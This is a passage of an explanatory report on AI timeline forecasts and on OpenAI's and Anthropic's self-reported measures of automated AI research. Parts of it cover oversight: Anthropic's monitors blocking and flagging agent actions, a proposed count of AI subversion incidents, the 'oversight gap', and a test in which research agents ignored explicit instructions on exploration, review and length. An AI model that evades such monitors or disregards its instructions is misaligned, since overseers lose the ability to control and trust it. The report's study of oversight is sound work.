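These figures ignore changes in computing power and any help that AI gives to research, so they are not the project's forecasts, but they show why the required horizon matters so much less if growth is faster than exponential. The shrinking doubling times add up to a finite total, here 40 months, after which the horizon has no limit. In the last column, the date changes by only four months depending on whether the milestone requires a horizon of one year or ten.

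The choice between the two columns therefore matters more than most other inputs. In December 2025, Kokotajlo replaced faster-than-exponential growth with a plain exponential while keeping his other settings, and the predicted arrival of the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. With the four-month doubling time seen since 2024, the plain exponential gave 2030.

### Does the horizon go to infinity?

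In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explains why he expects time horizons to grow faster than exponentially. He argues that an AI will at some point be better than the best human at essentially every task, however long, so its time horizon would be infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so the real curve must eventually rise faster than an exponential. He doubts that this would happen in one sudden jump, and expects a period of gradually faster growth first.

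He also argues that going from a 100-year task to a 500-year task requires fewer new skills than going from one minute to five. An AI that can finish the 100-year task can already plan, notice its mistakes and change course, and these abilities help with any long task. In the project's newer model, he puts a 90% probability on faster-than-exponential growth.

The argument shows at most that the curve must bend at some point, and a forecaster needs to know when. Lifland calls this one of the method's two biggest limitations. He set the amount of bending mainly by judging how hard various jumps in task length would be, and gave only a little weight to the fit to past data. He also expects the logistic curve relating success to task length to flatten as AI gets better at long tasks, though he acknowledges this does not seem to have happened yet. The other main limitation is that people "disagree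 wildly" about the capability an automated coder would need.

Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, raised another problem with METR's practice of averaging only the successful human attempts. If one person in 10,000 can do a task in an hour and an AI succeeds at it 30% of the time, the AI counts as failing at one-hour tasks even though it beats nearly everyone. Whether an AI that outperforms humans has an infinite horizon depends on how the researchers treat such cases.

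A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog doubted that the requirement has to be infinite. The reader reasoned that an engineer who works for 40 years and spends a quarter of that time on software does ten years of software work in a lifetime, so an AI with an 80% chance of finishing a ten-year job would already exceed any individual. This is a reasonable definition of a superhuman individual, but the automated coder replaces a whole staff of programmers, who together can complete projects that would take one person a century.

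Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* challenges the idea that skills at tasks of one length carry over to longer ones. Its author led two software projects of very different sizes. Writely, which became Google Docs, took about one person-year. Its three founders each built a part, fixed problems as they came up and could keep the whole system in their heads. Scalyr, a system for analysing web application logs, took about 100 person-years. There he had to find single changes that would remove whole classes of faults, redirect the company's work over several years after its largest customer left, and choose a few measurements that would reveal a slowdown across thousands of servers. He says he could not have done this with the skills he had when he built Writely, and that some of his habits from that time would have got in the way.

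He also argues that large projects don't divide cleanly into tasks. A programmer who finishes one part understands the rest slightly better, and 20 of these small lessons can lead her to rethink the design. If a separate AI agent does each part and then loses its memory, those lessons don't accumulate.

This is one person's experience, but it bears directly on the premise that long tasks need few new skills. If he is right, a trend measured on tasks of a few hours is weak evidence about projects lasting years, and the doublings could become harder. The objection applies less to the automated coder, because some of the work he describes at Scalyr is strategy, which an AI company could leave to its research managers. But the coder would still have to plan large changes to complex systems and notice when a plan is failing.

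By August 2026, the project had accepted much of the criticism. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists two "huge weaknesses" of the method. People disagree about how much faster than exponential the growth should be, and it is unclear which horizon, if any finite one, corresponds to an automated coder.

### Benchmarks plus gaps

The second method in 2025, which avoided choosing a single horizon, began by estimating when AI would match the best humans on five problems from RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research problems. The target was a score of 1.5, higher than about 95% of human attempts. The median person scored 0.66 in eight hours, and the best AI at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored about 0.6. An S-shaped curve fitted to past scores reached the target in 2026.

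Lifland and Jurkovic then listed the gaps that would remain between such an AI and a superhuman coder, each defined to be harder to cross than the last. They estimated how long each would take to cross at the pace of progress in 2024. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made its own estimates with the same method.

| Remaining gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long projects with clear instructions and tests | 18 months | 16 months | 12.7 months |
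| Large changes in codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no tests supplied | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that depend on one another | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The specialised work of AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Thirty times the speed and numbers | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 43 | 33 | 75 |

The sums are approximate, because medians do not add exactly and the simulation shortened the later gaps as AI sped up research. The method gave median dates of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. After allowing for things outside the model, such as political intervention, they moved these to 2030, 2028 and 2033.

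FutureSearch was more optimistic than the others about long tasks, but other factors made its forecast later. Dan Schwarz, who worked on the forecast, explains the differences in *Superhuman Coders in AI 2027 - Not So Fast*. The largest difference concerned feedback. Companies train AI with signals such as software tests, and working without them may require examples of good work that people have to produce. If a task takes people six months, Schwarz finds it hard to imagine that building an AI to do it would take much less than six months, since people would need about that long to create the examples or check the results.

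He also regards a 20,000-line change to a huge codebase as a different kind of work from a small change, so he has little confidence in extending a trend to it. His group expected the price of running AI to fall about tenfold a year, while the other forecasters assumed a roughly 50-fold fall. And he thought software work involves a lot of communication, such as agreeing who does which part and how to fit the parts together, even when someone else has chosen the project.

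In the forecast itself, Lifland replied to the worry about feedback by arguing that an AI able to manage long and difficult projects would already have encountered many vague sub-problems, so it should have less left to learn. He conceded that progress on problems with easily checked answers had repeatedly surprised him, while the effect on real work had been smaller than he expected. In METR's November 2026 tests, models did worst on work that no program could check. This suggests that FutureSearch was right to treat feedback as the main obstacle, though the tests do not show how many months it adds.

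The move to the automated coder removed one of these disputes. The new milestone doesn't require 30 times the speed and numbers, so it mostly eliminates a gap that FutureSearch estimated at more than a year and the others at about half a year.

### Coding uplift

Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he would much prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, if the data existed. By August 2026, the project favoured this method over its two others. The inputs to a simplified version are today's uplift, its growth rate and the uplift at which an automated coder exists.

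The model assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so subtracting one leaves only the gain that AI provides. If u is today's uplift, U is the target and D is the doubling time, the wait is:

wait = D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, has to rise from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that puts the automated coder in May 2028. The next table repeats the calculation for other targets and two other estimates of today's uplift, keeping the five-month doubling time.

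| Uplift at the milestone | If uplift is 1.2 today | If uplift is 2 today | If uplift is 4 today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27 months | 16 months (December 2027) | 8 months |
| 20 | 33 months | 21 months (May 2028) | 13 months |
| 32 | 36 months | 25 months (September 2028) | 17 months |
| 100 | 45 months | 33 months (May 2029) | 25 months |

Uncertainty about the target uplift has a limited effect on the forecast. The project's full model implies an uplift of 32, and using that instead of 20 adds less than four months. A target of 100 adds only a year. For time horizons, however, reasonable estimates of the target differ by a factor of a thousand, and some people think it is infinite.

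But the starting point is much harder to establish than METR's time horizon, and raising it from 1.2 to 4 changes every date by about 20 months. A METR study in early 2026 found that AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times faster, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them 4 times faster on average, but an earlier METR study had found that people systematically overestimate how much AI speeds them up. Kokotajlo's starting value of 2 is a compromise between these sources, informed by a private estimate of 1.7 for AI research work as a whole.

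The growth rate has the same problem. The uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain above 1 grew 12-fold, doubling about every two months. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first is a median from a survey of 30 of the heaviest users of the company's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean. The later survey also concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually strong for its date, and correcting for that gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Lifland and colleagues argue that if employees exaggerate by a constant proportion, the growth rate is unaffected. Kokotajlo nevertheless chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought uplift was growing more slowly.

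The project's earlier forecast also did worst on uplift. Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the project's own estimate, uplift had reached only 17% of what *AI 2027* had predicted for that date. The AI Futures Project replied that the scenario's starting value was too high because METR's study showing that AI could slow developers down had not yet come out. It said that uplift at the end of 2025 was about what it had believed it to be at the start of that year, and that counting this as slow progress is arguably too harsh. The reply is fair about the growth during 2025, but it also shows that the forecasters misjudged the current level of the quantity they now rely on most.

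A reader of the AI Futures Project's August update questioned whether uplift is the right measure, arguing that multiplying the output of zero programmers still gives zero. A programmer whose output rises 20-fold could be spending all her time on the one-twentieth of the work that AI cannot do. If the company dismissed her, that part would not get done, and the software might not work without it. Uplift could keep growing for years without AI becoming an automated coder.

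The reply in the discussion was that AI will continuously take on more of the work, so uplift indicates how close it is to doing everything. This is plausible if the hard tasks are spread evenly, but the project's full model has a setting that determines whether AI masters the tasks at about the same time or leaves a long tail of difficult ones. The model produces the target of 32 after the forecasters have set today's uplift and its growth rate, so the target is not independent evidence that programmers have become unnecessary. Halstead, one of the update's authors, worries about one kind of long tail. If the last obstacle is whether people can trust an AI's judgement and honesty, and these improve more slowly than technical skill, the uplift trend may slow before it reaches the milestone.

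### Revenue and the agreement between methods

The third method uses revenue. The project fitted an exponential curve relating the revenue of the leading AI company to the Epoch Capabilities Index, and found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecasters then guessed how much a company would earn when it first had an automated coder. Because they expected a slowdown, they assumed that revenue was growing fivefold to sevenfold a year, although Anthropic's had grown tenfold annually for several years.

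Revenue is easy to measure, but it can change for reasons unrelated to capability. Lifland and colleagues mention that companies may devote more of their computing to customers or earn higher margins. Readers added that adoption and generous financing can raise revenue while capability stays the same, and that competition between similar models can lower it. The revenue method is the furthest of the three from programming, and the forecasters gave uplift the most weight.

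All three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder, which Kokotajlo found striking. He wrote that he had "just made guesses about the parameters" without working out the answers before the group calculated the results. The agreement made him somewhat more confident.

The agreement is weak evidence, though. Each method depends on the horizon, uplift or revenue at which an automated coder exists. Nobody has observed these values, and the same people chose all three. Someone who thinks the milestone is about two years away will tend to pick values that fit. The forecasters concede that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he chose his uplift settings, though they otherwise tried not to look at results.

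### How the medians moved

The medians below include each forecaster's adjustments for factors outside the models.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 | Jurkovic 2028, FutureSearch 2033 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
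| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | Halstead January 2029 |

The dates first moved later, mainly because the forecasters corrected their models. In May 2025, after outside criticism, Lifland changed how the two original methods treated diminishing returns and several smaller matters, which added 18 months to one forecast and 15 months to the other. He and his colleagues later found that a coding error had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before the milestone, making the dates about nine months too early. The new model of December 2025 gave dates three to five years later than the old one. About two years of the change came from lower estimates of the speed-up before the milestone, and the rest came from slower assumed growth in staff and computing, a limit on computing for experiments, and revised settings for the time horizon. The project said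 these corrections had changed its views more than the new evidence about AI had.

In 2026 the dates moved earlier, and evidence accounted for more of the change than it had before. Kokotajlo and colleagues cite faster growth in horizons on METR's revised suite, results for newly tested models, and their own shorter estimates of the doubling time. By August, they judged that AI progress was running at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, up from about 65% in February. At 75% of that pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The project's November 2026 update again moved its forecasts for the intelligence explosion earlier.

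The spread around these medians is wide. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive before January 2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after April 2030. Lifland's equivalent dates were June 2027 and October 2070. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, several newspapers had exaggerated how far the forecast had slipped by comparing the scenario's 2027, which its authors considered the most likely single year, with later medians.

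The forecasts' treatment of slowdowns has also changed. Since August 2026, they have described what would happen if AI developed as fast as is technically feasible, without a government or company slowing it down. Before then, the forecasters had not settled whether to allow for slowdowns, and some assumed there would be none. A reader who expects regulation or voluntary pauses should therefore expect the milestone later than the newest medians.

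### Would a company rather lay off its programmers?

The test for the automated coder is clearly worded, but no company will ever face the choice it describes, between dismissing its programmers and giving up AI. A company can keep both, and the project's own figures imply that it should. On the stricter definition, AI working alone at the milestone only equals human programmers working alone. The model also implies that people and AI working together would by then produce 20 to 32 times as much as the people could alone. A company that gave up either one would therefore lose about 95% or more of its programming output. It would presumably keep both, so the milestone could pass without any layoffs.

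Layoffs are therefore poor evidence either way. A company might dismiss programmers to save money long before its AI could work unaided, or keep hiring them long after. An outsider would need to know what managers would do in a situation that never arises, and the managers might not know either.

A company could try to find out by giving one team only AI and another only people. METR's experience suggests that the people-only half of this experiment gets harder to run as AI improves, because the developers who benefit most from AI are the least willing to work without it. People who have used AI for years may also have lost some of their old skills, and the company's software may have become hard for anyone but its AI agents to follow. Giving up AI would then do the company serious harm, so it might prefer to lay off its programmers even if the AI alone worked rather badly. The project's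 stricter definition avoids this problem by imagining the AI in the company as it is today, but that makes the comparison even more hypothetical.

The test also depends on who counts as a programmer. Research scientists at AI companies write code, so a company that dismissed its software engineers but kept its scientists would still have people who could correct the AI. The reader who raised the problem of multiplying zero programmers similarly distinguished between a programmer who plans a component and has AI write it, and a manager who asks for a result and has AI do the planning as well. The second case is much closer to what the danger argument depends on, but the reader wondered where a company without programmers would find managers who understood code well enough to work that way.

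The same reader suggested measuring autonomy more directly, by looking at how much programming experience people have at small companies that ship successful software, or at whether hiring more staff who can't program leads to more code. Outsiders could collect some of this evidence without a company's cooperation. But it would show what people with little training can build from scratch, which is easier than maintaining the large, specialised systems that leading AI companies use to train their models.

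## OpenAI's research intern and Anthropic's automation index

AI companies keep records that would show how much of their programming and research AI does alone, including which jobs staff hand to AI agents, how often the agents finish, and how often somebody has to step in. In September 2026 two companies published some of this information. OpenAI announced that it had reached a milestone it had set itself, an "automated research intern", and Anthropic launched an index of how much of its research and development its Claude models carry out. Each company wrote its own definition, gathered the evidence and scored itself.

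### The intern and its deadline

According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted in October 2025 that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable automated researcher by March 2028. Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, described the first of these systems as an "autonomous AI research intern" that would handle tasks that take a person a few days.

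On September 6, 2026, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had met the goal. It defined a research intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some tasks that would take an experienced person a few days. The task length was the same as in Heaven's article in March, so OpenAI had not shortened it to fit the result. But the new definition said "under human direction" where the earlier description had said "autonomous". A system could fit both descriptions if a person only sets its task, but it would be far from autonomous if a person corrects its work at every stage.

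The definition sets no minimum success rate, so a system that finishes only one three-day task in ten "can" carry out such tasks. It also doesn't limit how often a person may help. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result.

Much of the evidence concerned how heavily researchers use agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth more than $7,000. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. As eWeek notes, this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents rather than how many researchers they could replace. An agent's hours count the same whether its patch is never used or goes into the next model.

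OpenAI also reported that each active experimenter was running more experiments than at any time since January 2025, though the company had much more computing power by then. Perhaps more telling, researchers had begun asking their colleagues for less technical help, and one team had stopped holding its help sessions.

The success rate is the measurement closest to the definition. OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether its researchers' requests had succeeded, and sorted the requests by how long a person would need to do them. Success generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to intervene at least once. OpenAI's text gives no comparable figure for jobs lasting several days. OpenAI also excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably inflates the success rate, since agents do best on work that is easy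 to check.

Human help does not refute the claim, because interns normally need help. But it makes the claim less informative for someone worried about AI that improves itself without people.

### Which research jobs agents finish

In its November 18 update, OpenAI estimated that agents finished 13% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help in March and 35% in October. The rates below, by type of work, come from OpenAI, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The broad categories of communication, analysis and infrastructure may include some of the narrower jobs.

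| Type of work | Tasks agents finished unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Agents were good at watching and explaining, and much worse at building the things a new model needs.

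OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its people. This is the closest thing so far to a measurement of the automated coder, but the comparison is loose because a research team includes people who aren't programmers and nobody had to make the trade. A company could repeat the question every few months to see whether the answer approaches 100%, which would be a better guide than waiting for layoffs.

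The staff credited people with most of the ideas. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), pre-training researchers attributed every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra to humans. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on the day of the update, they said they worked out some ideas with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said the main idea came from a human but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. Another researcher had no confidence that humans would keep this advantage for long.

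### Naam's nine minutes

Ramez Naam uses company data of this kind to criticize METR-based forecasts. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he calculates that the tasks agents complete 80% of the time are about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for vague or impossible requests and faulty tools. He then estimated METR's 80% horizon from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The results were roughly six hours, 41 times Google's figure, and roughly nine hours, 33 times OpenAI's. He says the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates the length of real tasks that agents can complete by a factor of more than 100.

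Some of this gap exists because the two sides count different people's hours. In Kwa and colleagues' comparison, METR's contractors took five to 18 times as long as people who knew the code. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own experienced staff, dividing 33 by those ratios leaves a gap of between two- and sevenfold. Naam puts the difference between the two groups at up to tenfold and argues that this is too small to explain the whole gap. He is right, but the unexplained part is much smaller than his headline figures.

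His claim that the gap is growing matters more, because a constant gap would only delay forecasts by a fixed number of doublings. OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. Two points determine the logistic curve that METR uses, so the table uses the middle of each range (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours) to calculate the horizons that the success rates imply.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
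| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is within the range of METR's trends, while the 80% horizon barely moved. Naam bases his claim of slow growth on the 80% figures, and he seems to be right about those. Someone who used the same company's 50% figures would conclude that real work was roughly keeping pace with the benchmark.

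The two horizons diverge because the curve flattened, as agents got much better at long tasks but still failed a persistent share of short ones. Lifland had expected the curve to flatten as AI improved at long tasks. A more mundane explanation is that some requests fail at any length because the researcher worded them badly or a tool broke, which holds down the 80% horizon however capable the model is. Naam's adjustment is meant to account for these failures, and he says the remaining uncertainty doesn't change any of his overall conclusions much. Two points per month are too few to tell which explanation is right, and the 80% horizons lie well outside the range of the data.

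The other difficulty is that staff choose what to delegate. Success rates could understate progress if staff delegate harder tasks over time, but OpenAI warned that part of the measured gain might come from a change in which tasks people hand over. If staff have learned what agents are good at and give them more of it, the success rate rises without any improvement in the model. Only a fixed set of tasks would separate changes in the tasks from changes in the model, but that would be a benchmark, and Naam objects to how tidy benchmarks are. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded before most of these figures came out, lists the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

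### Two unpublished papers

OpenAI's definition covers only "well-defined" tasks. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in AI as Normal Technology in July 2026, describes how Peter Kirgis and colleagues at Princeton, with co-authors from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested what happens without that limit.

The team asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions. It gave AI agents the questions, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use. The agents could not have seen the answers in training or found them online. The researchers, who had spent months on the same problems, reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

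Kirgis and colleagues spent more than 100 hours reading the agents' logs to find out why. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. Their own automated reviews found many of the faults that the experts later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats to their existing results. Both agents stopped with hours left and more than half of the model budget unspent, although the team had encouraged them to use it.

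Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach. The test predates GPT-6 Astra, and newer agents may do better.

These results are compatible with OpenAI's claim. A supervisor could have sent the agents back to the promising direction with better data, and a system that does good work after such a correction may deserve to be called an intern. But the agents also ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore, how often to seek review and how long the paper could be. That is harder to reconcile with the claim, because following instructions is a large part of working "under human direction".

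The open-ended test is more relevant than the intern to the argument that AI will soon improve itself without people, because doing so would require an AI that can choose a direction and abandon it for good reasons. In OpenAI's own classification of agents' work in August, high-level planning was still a minimal part of what they did.

### What it means for Claude to "lead"

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post published on September 17, 2026, estimates how much people still had to direct an agent, whereas OpenAI's researchers estimated whether an agent finished a job.

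Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which it calls a prototype, uses a scale developed by Epoch AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5 it would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and deploy a solution.

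Anthropic had Claude models rate the company's work using internal records, including Slack messages. Claude was at AL4 for less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and for 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none that Anthropic measured was at AL5. Anthropic had published no later figure by late November, when an Infobae article still cited the one for August.

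The scorer is the weakest part of the method. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic concedes that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk. Even an impartial rater could judge only from the written record. If a researcher tells colleagues on Slack that Claude built a tool but doesn't mention the afternoon she spent fixing it, the record makes Claude's share look larger than it was.

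The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months could reflect only a modest improvement in ability if most work was already at AL3, just below the threshold. It could also reflect a change in how people work. A researcher who stops checking each step and reads only the final result moves her task from AL3 towards AL4, even if the model has not improved. The index is a poor measure of capability because it would rise if Anthropic's staff became less careful. People who worry about losing control of AI research might still want to know about the change, whatever caused it.

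The percentage also depends on how one weights the tasks. If agents are cheap, researchers will ask them for hundreds of small analyses that nobody would have done by hand. If every task counts equally, AI's share will then rise even if AI has taken over nothing that people used to do. But OpenAI observed in September that the jobs hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort, so a percentage weighted by human hours could stay low while AI did most of the other work.

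Anthropic published figures on supervision alongside the index. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked their actions before they took effect. It made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one action in 47,000, or over 20,000 in total. A second system reviewed the agents' activity afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly 50, or one in 2,000, went to human reviewers.

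### Fourteen other measurements

A high share of AI-led work is more worrying if people are missing the AI's mistakes, and the index alone cannot show whether they are. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics that would help answer such questions. They argue that most existing data consists of benchmarks, which focus on software and do not measure changes in a company's productivity. Data on the consequences of automation is scarcer still. They are especially concerned with the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets.

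The table lists some of their metrics and what each would add to the figures that OpenAI and Anthropic have published.

| Metric | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Randomised trials comparing people and AI | Whether AI speeds up research when staff cannot choose which tasks it gets |
| How researchers spend their time | Whether people are still doing the work, or mostly directing and checking it |
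| Reviews of how well past oversight worked | How many of the AI's errors got past the people checking |
| AI subversion incidents | How often AI systems act against the people in charge of them |
| AI's use in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI has moved from routine jobs to choices that matter |
| Capital's share of research spending | Whether companies are spending more on computing relative to staff |

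The last of these needs no judgement about who "led" a task, and an auditor could check it in the accounts. If AI were replacing researchers, spending would shift from salaries to computing. But the same shift would occur if a company merely trained larger models, so Chan and colleagues recommend using the metrics together. They would be concerned, for example, if a company began to use AI in more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in AI-generated work.

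The companies have already started on some of these. OpenAI surveyed its staff, and Anthropic reported that safety work received about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one week of July. Anthropic's count of blocked actions is related to subversion incidents but cannot replace a count of them, because it omits actions the monitor missed. Finding those would take the kind of retrospective review that Chan and colleagues rate as the most laborious oversight metric.

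They do not expect companies to publish everything. Governments could collect the more sensitive figures confidentially and perhaps release industry-wide totals, while independent researchers could estimate headcounts and computing use from public sources.

### The author as judge

*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that evidence about automated AI research currently depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". CSET considers the existing evidence insufficient for forecasting how automation will progress.

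Figures that companies score themselves are still useful. OpenAI published a 25% success rate on an important kind of engineering and reported that people had supplied nearly all the main ideas. Neither result helps a company look close to automating research. It is also unclear whether a company would want to overstate or understate its progress. A high figure impresses investors but also makes regulation more likely, and Anthropic published its index while its chief executive was calling for slower development. If a company keeps its method the same, the trend in its figures can be informative even when the figures themselves are wrong, but OpenAI changed its method between September and November.

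Outside judges would remove the conflict of interest, and Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. METR has already assessed a related question, how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. It was free to publish its main conclusions, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that says AI may soon double its pace of progress.

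Anthropic's reason is serious, since publishing research secrets could cause the acceleration that the assessment was meant to track. But readers now have to trust METR where they previously had to trust Anthropic. METR had access to the redacted material, but reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

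OpenAI could have removed much of the doubt about its research intern by setting better rules in October 2025, without revealing any secrets. It could have said what proportion of multi-day tasks the system had to finish, how much help it could have, and who outside the company would check a sample. The curve implied by OpenAI's October 2026 figures gives the system about a 17% chance of finishing a three-day task unaided, though this extrapolates far beyond the tasks OpenAI reported on. The chance could be much higher if a researcher stepped in several times. Whether OpenAI's announcement is true depends on how many of those interventions count as "direction", and the definition sets no limit.

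## Full automation of AI research

Forecasters use at least four definitions of automated AI research, and they describe different events. An AI that meets OpenAI's description of a research intern would still work under human direction, but the argument that AI will improve itself out of human control depends on a system that could continue the research without people.

### Four definitions

Ajeya Cotra counts AI research as fully automated if dismissing the entire technical staff of the leading AI company would slow its progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25%. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she calls the 25% "pretty arbitrary" and says that a different threshold would make the milestone more or less extreme.

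The AI Futures Project forecasts a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) set the threshold roughly where a company would rather replace all its human researchers with AI than have a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has in mind a simpler event, in which a system can train a more powerful successor with "no-human-involved", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*.

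OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes OpenAI as saying it is "making strong progress" towards a model that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment". A model could fit that description while people still do part of the research.

The definitions differ mainly in what they compare the AI to. Cotra compares AI working alone to the whole company as it is, including both people and AI. The SAR definition compares the AI to an ideal team of people who have no AI. Clark's system only has to produce a better model than itself, however slowly, and OpenAI's could work alongside people throughout.

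Suppose a company's researchers would make one unit of progress a year without AI, and a team of the world's best researchers, also without AI, would make two. Also suppose the company's AI improves over four years.

| Year | Progress by staff and AI together | Progress by AI alone | OpenAI's automated researcher, read loosely | Clark's unaided successor | Superhuman AI researcher | Cotra's full automation |
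|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | Yes | No | No | No (progress stops without staff) |
| 2 | 3 | 0.3 | Yes | Yes | No | No (90% slower) |
| 3 | 6 | 2.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No (58% slower) |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes (20% slower) |

In year two, the AI could build a better successor on its own, but it would need more than three years to make the progress the staff could make in one year without the AI. In year three, it beats the world's best human team. Dismissing the staff would still slow the company's progress by more than half, so the company would keep them, and outsiders might notice nothing unusual.

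The order in the table isn't guaranteed. If the world's best team could make nine units a year, the AI of year four would meet Cotra's definition without being a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). But the SAR will probably arrive first, because Cotra compares the AI with people who are using it, and her standard rises as AI makes them more productive. The SAR is compared with a human team working without AI, which gets no such help.

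### Adequacy, parity, supremacy

Cotra also divides the transition into three thresholds. AI reaches adequacy in a field when it can make any progress there without people. No major sector of the economy has reached this point. Tractors have multiplied what a farmer can grow, but they would sit idle if nobody could do farm work. AI reaches parity when removing it would slow the field more than removing the people would. This extends the comparison behind the automated coder from programming to all of research. AI reaches supremacy when removing the people would speed the field up, as it would in chess if the goal were to win as many games as possible per dollar. Her 25% definition falls somewhat after parity.

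She expects AI research to reach adequacy in the next couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. Her forecast is therefore about two, four or five years, depending on the threshold. So she warns that a new definition can easily double or triple the median for people whose timelines are a few years long. For someone who expected adequacy in 30 years, another three years would lengthen the forecast by only a tenth.

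AI could also reach adequacy without anyone noticing. Cotra thinks nobody would bother to hand research over to AI that could barely do it, and she would not be totally shocked if AI had already reached this threshold. Perhaps tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code for years would eventually advance the field a little.

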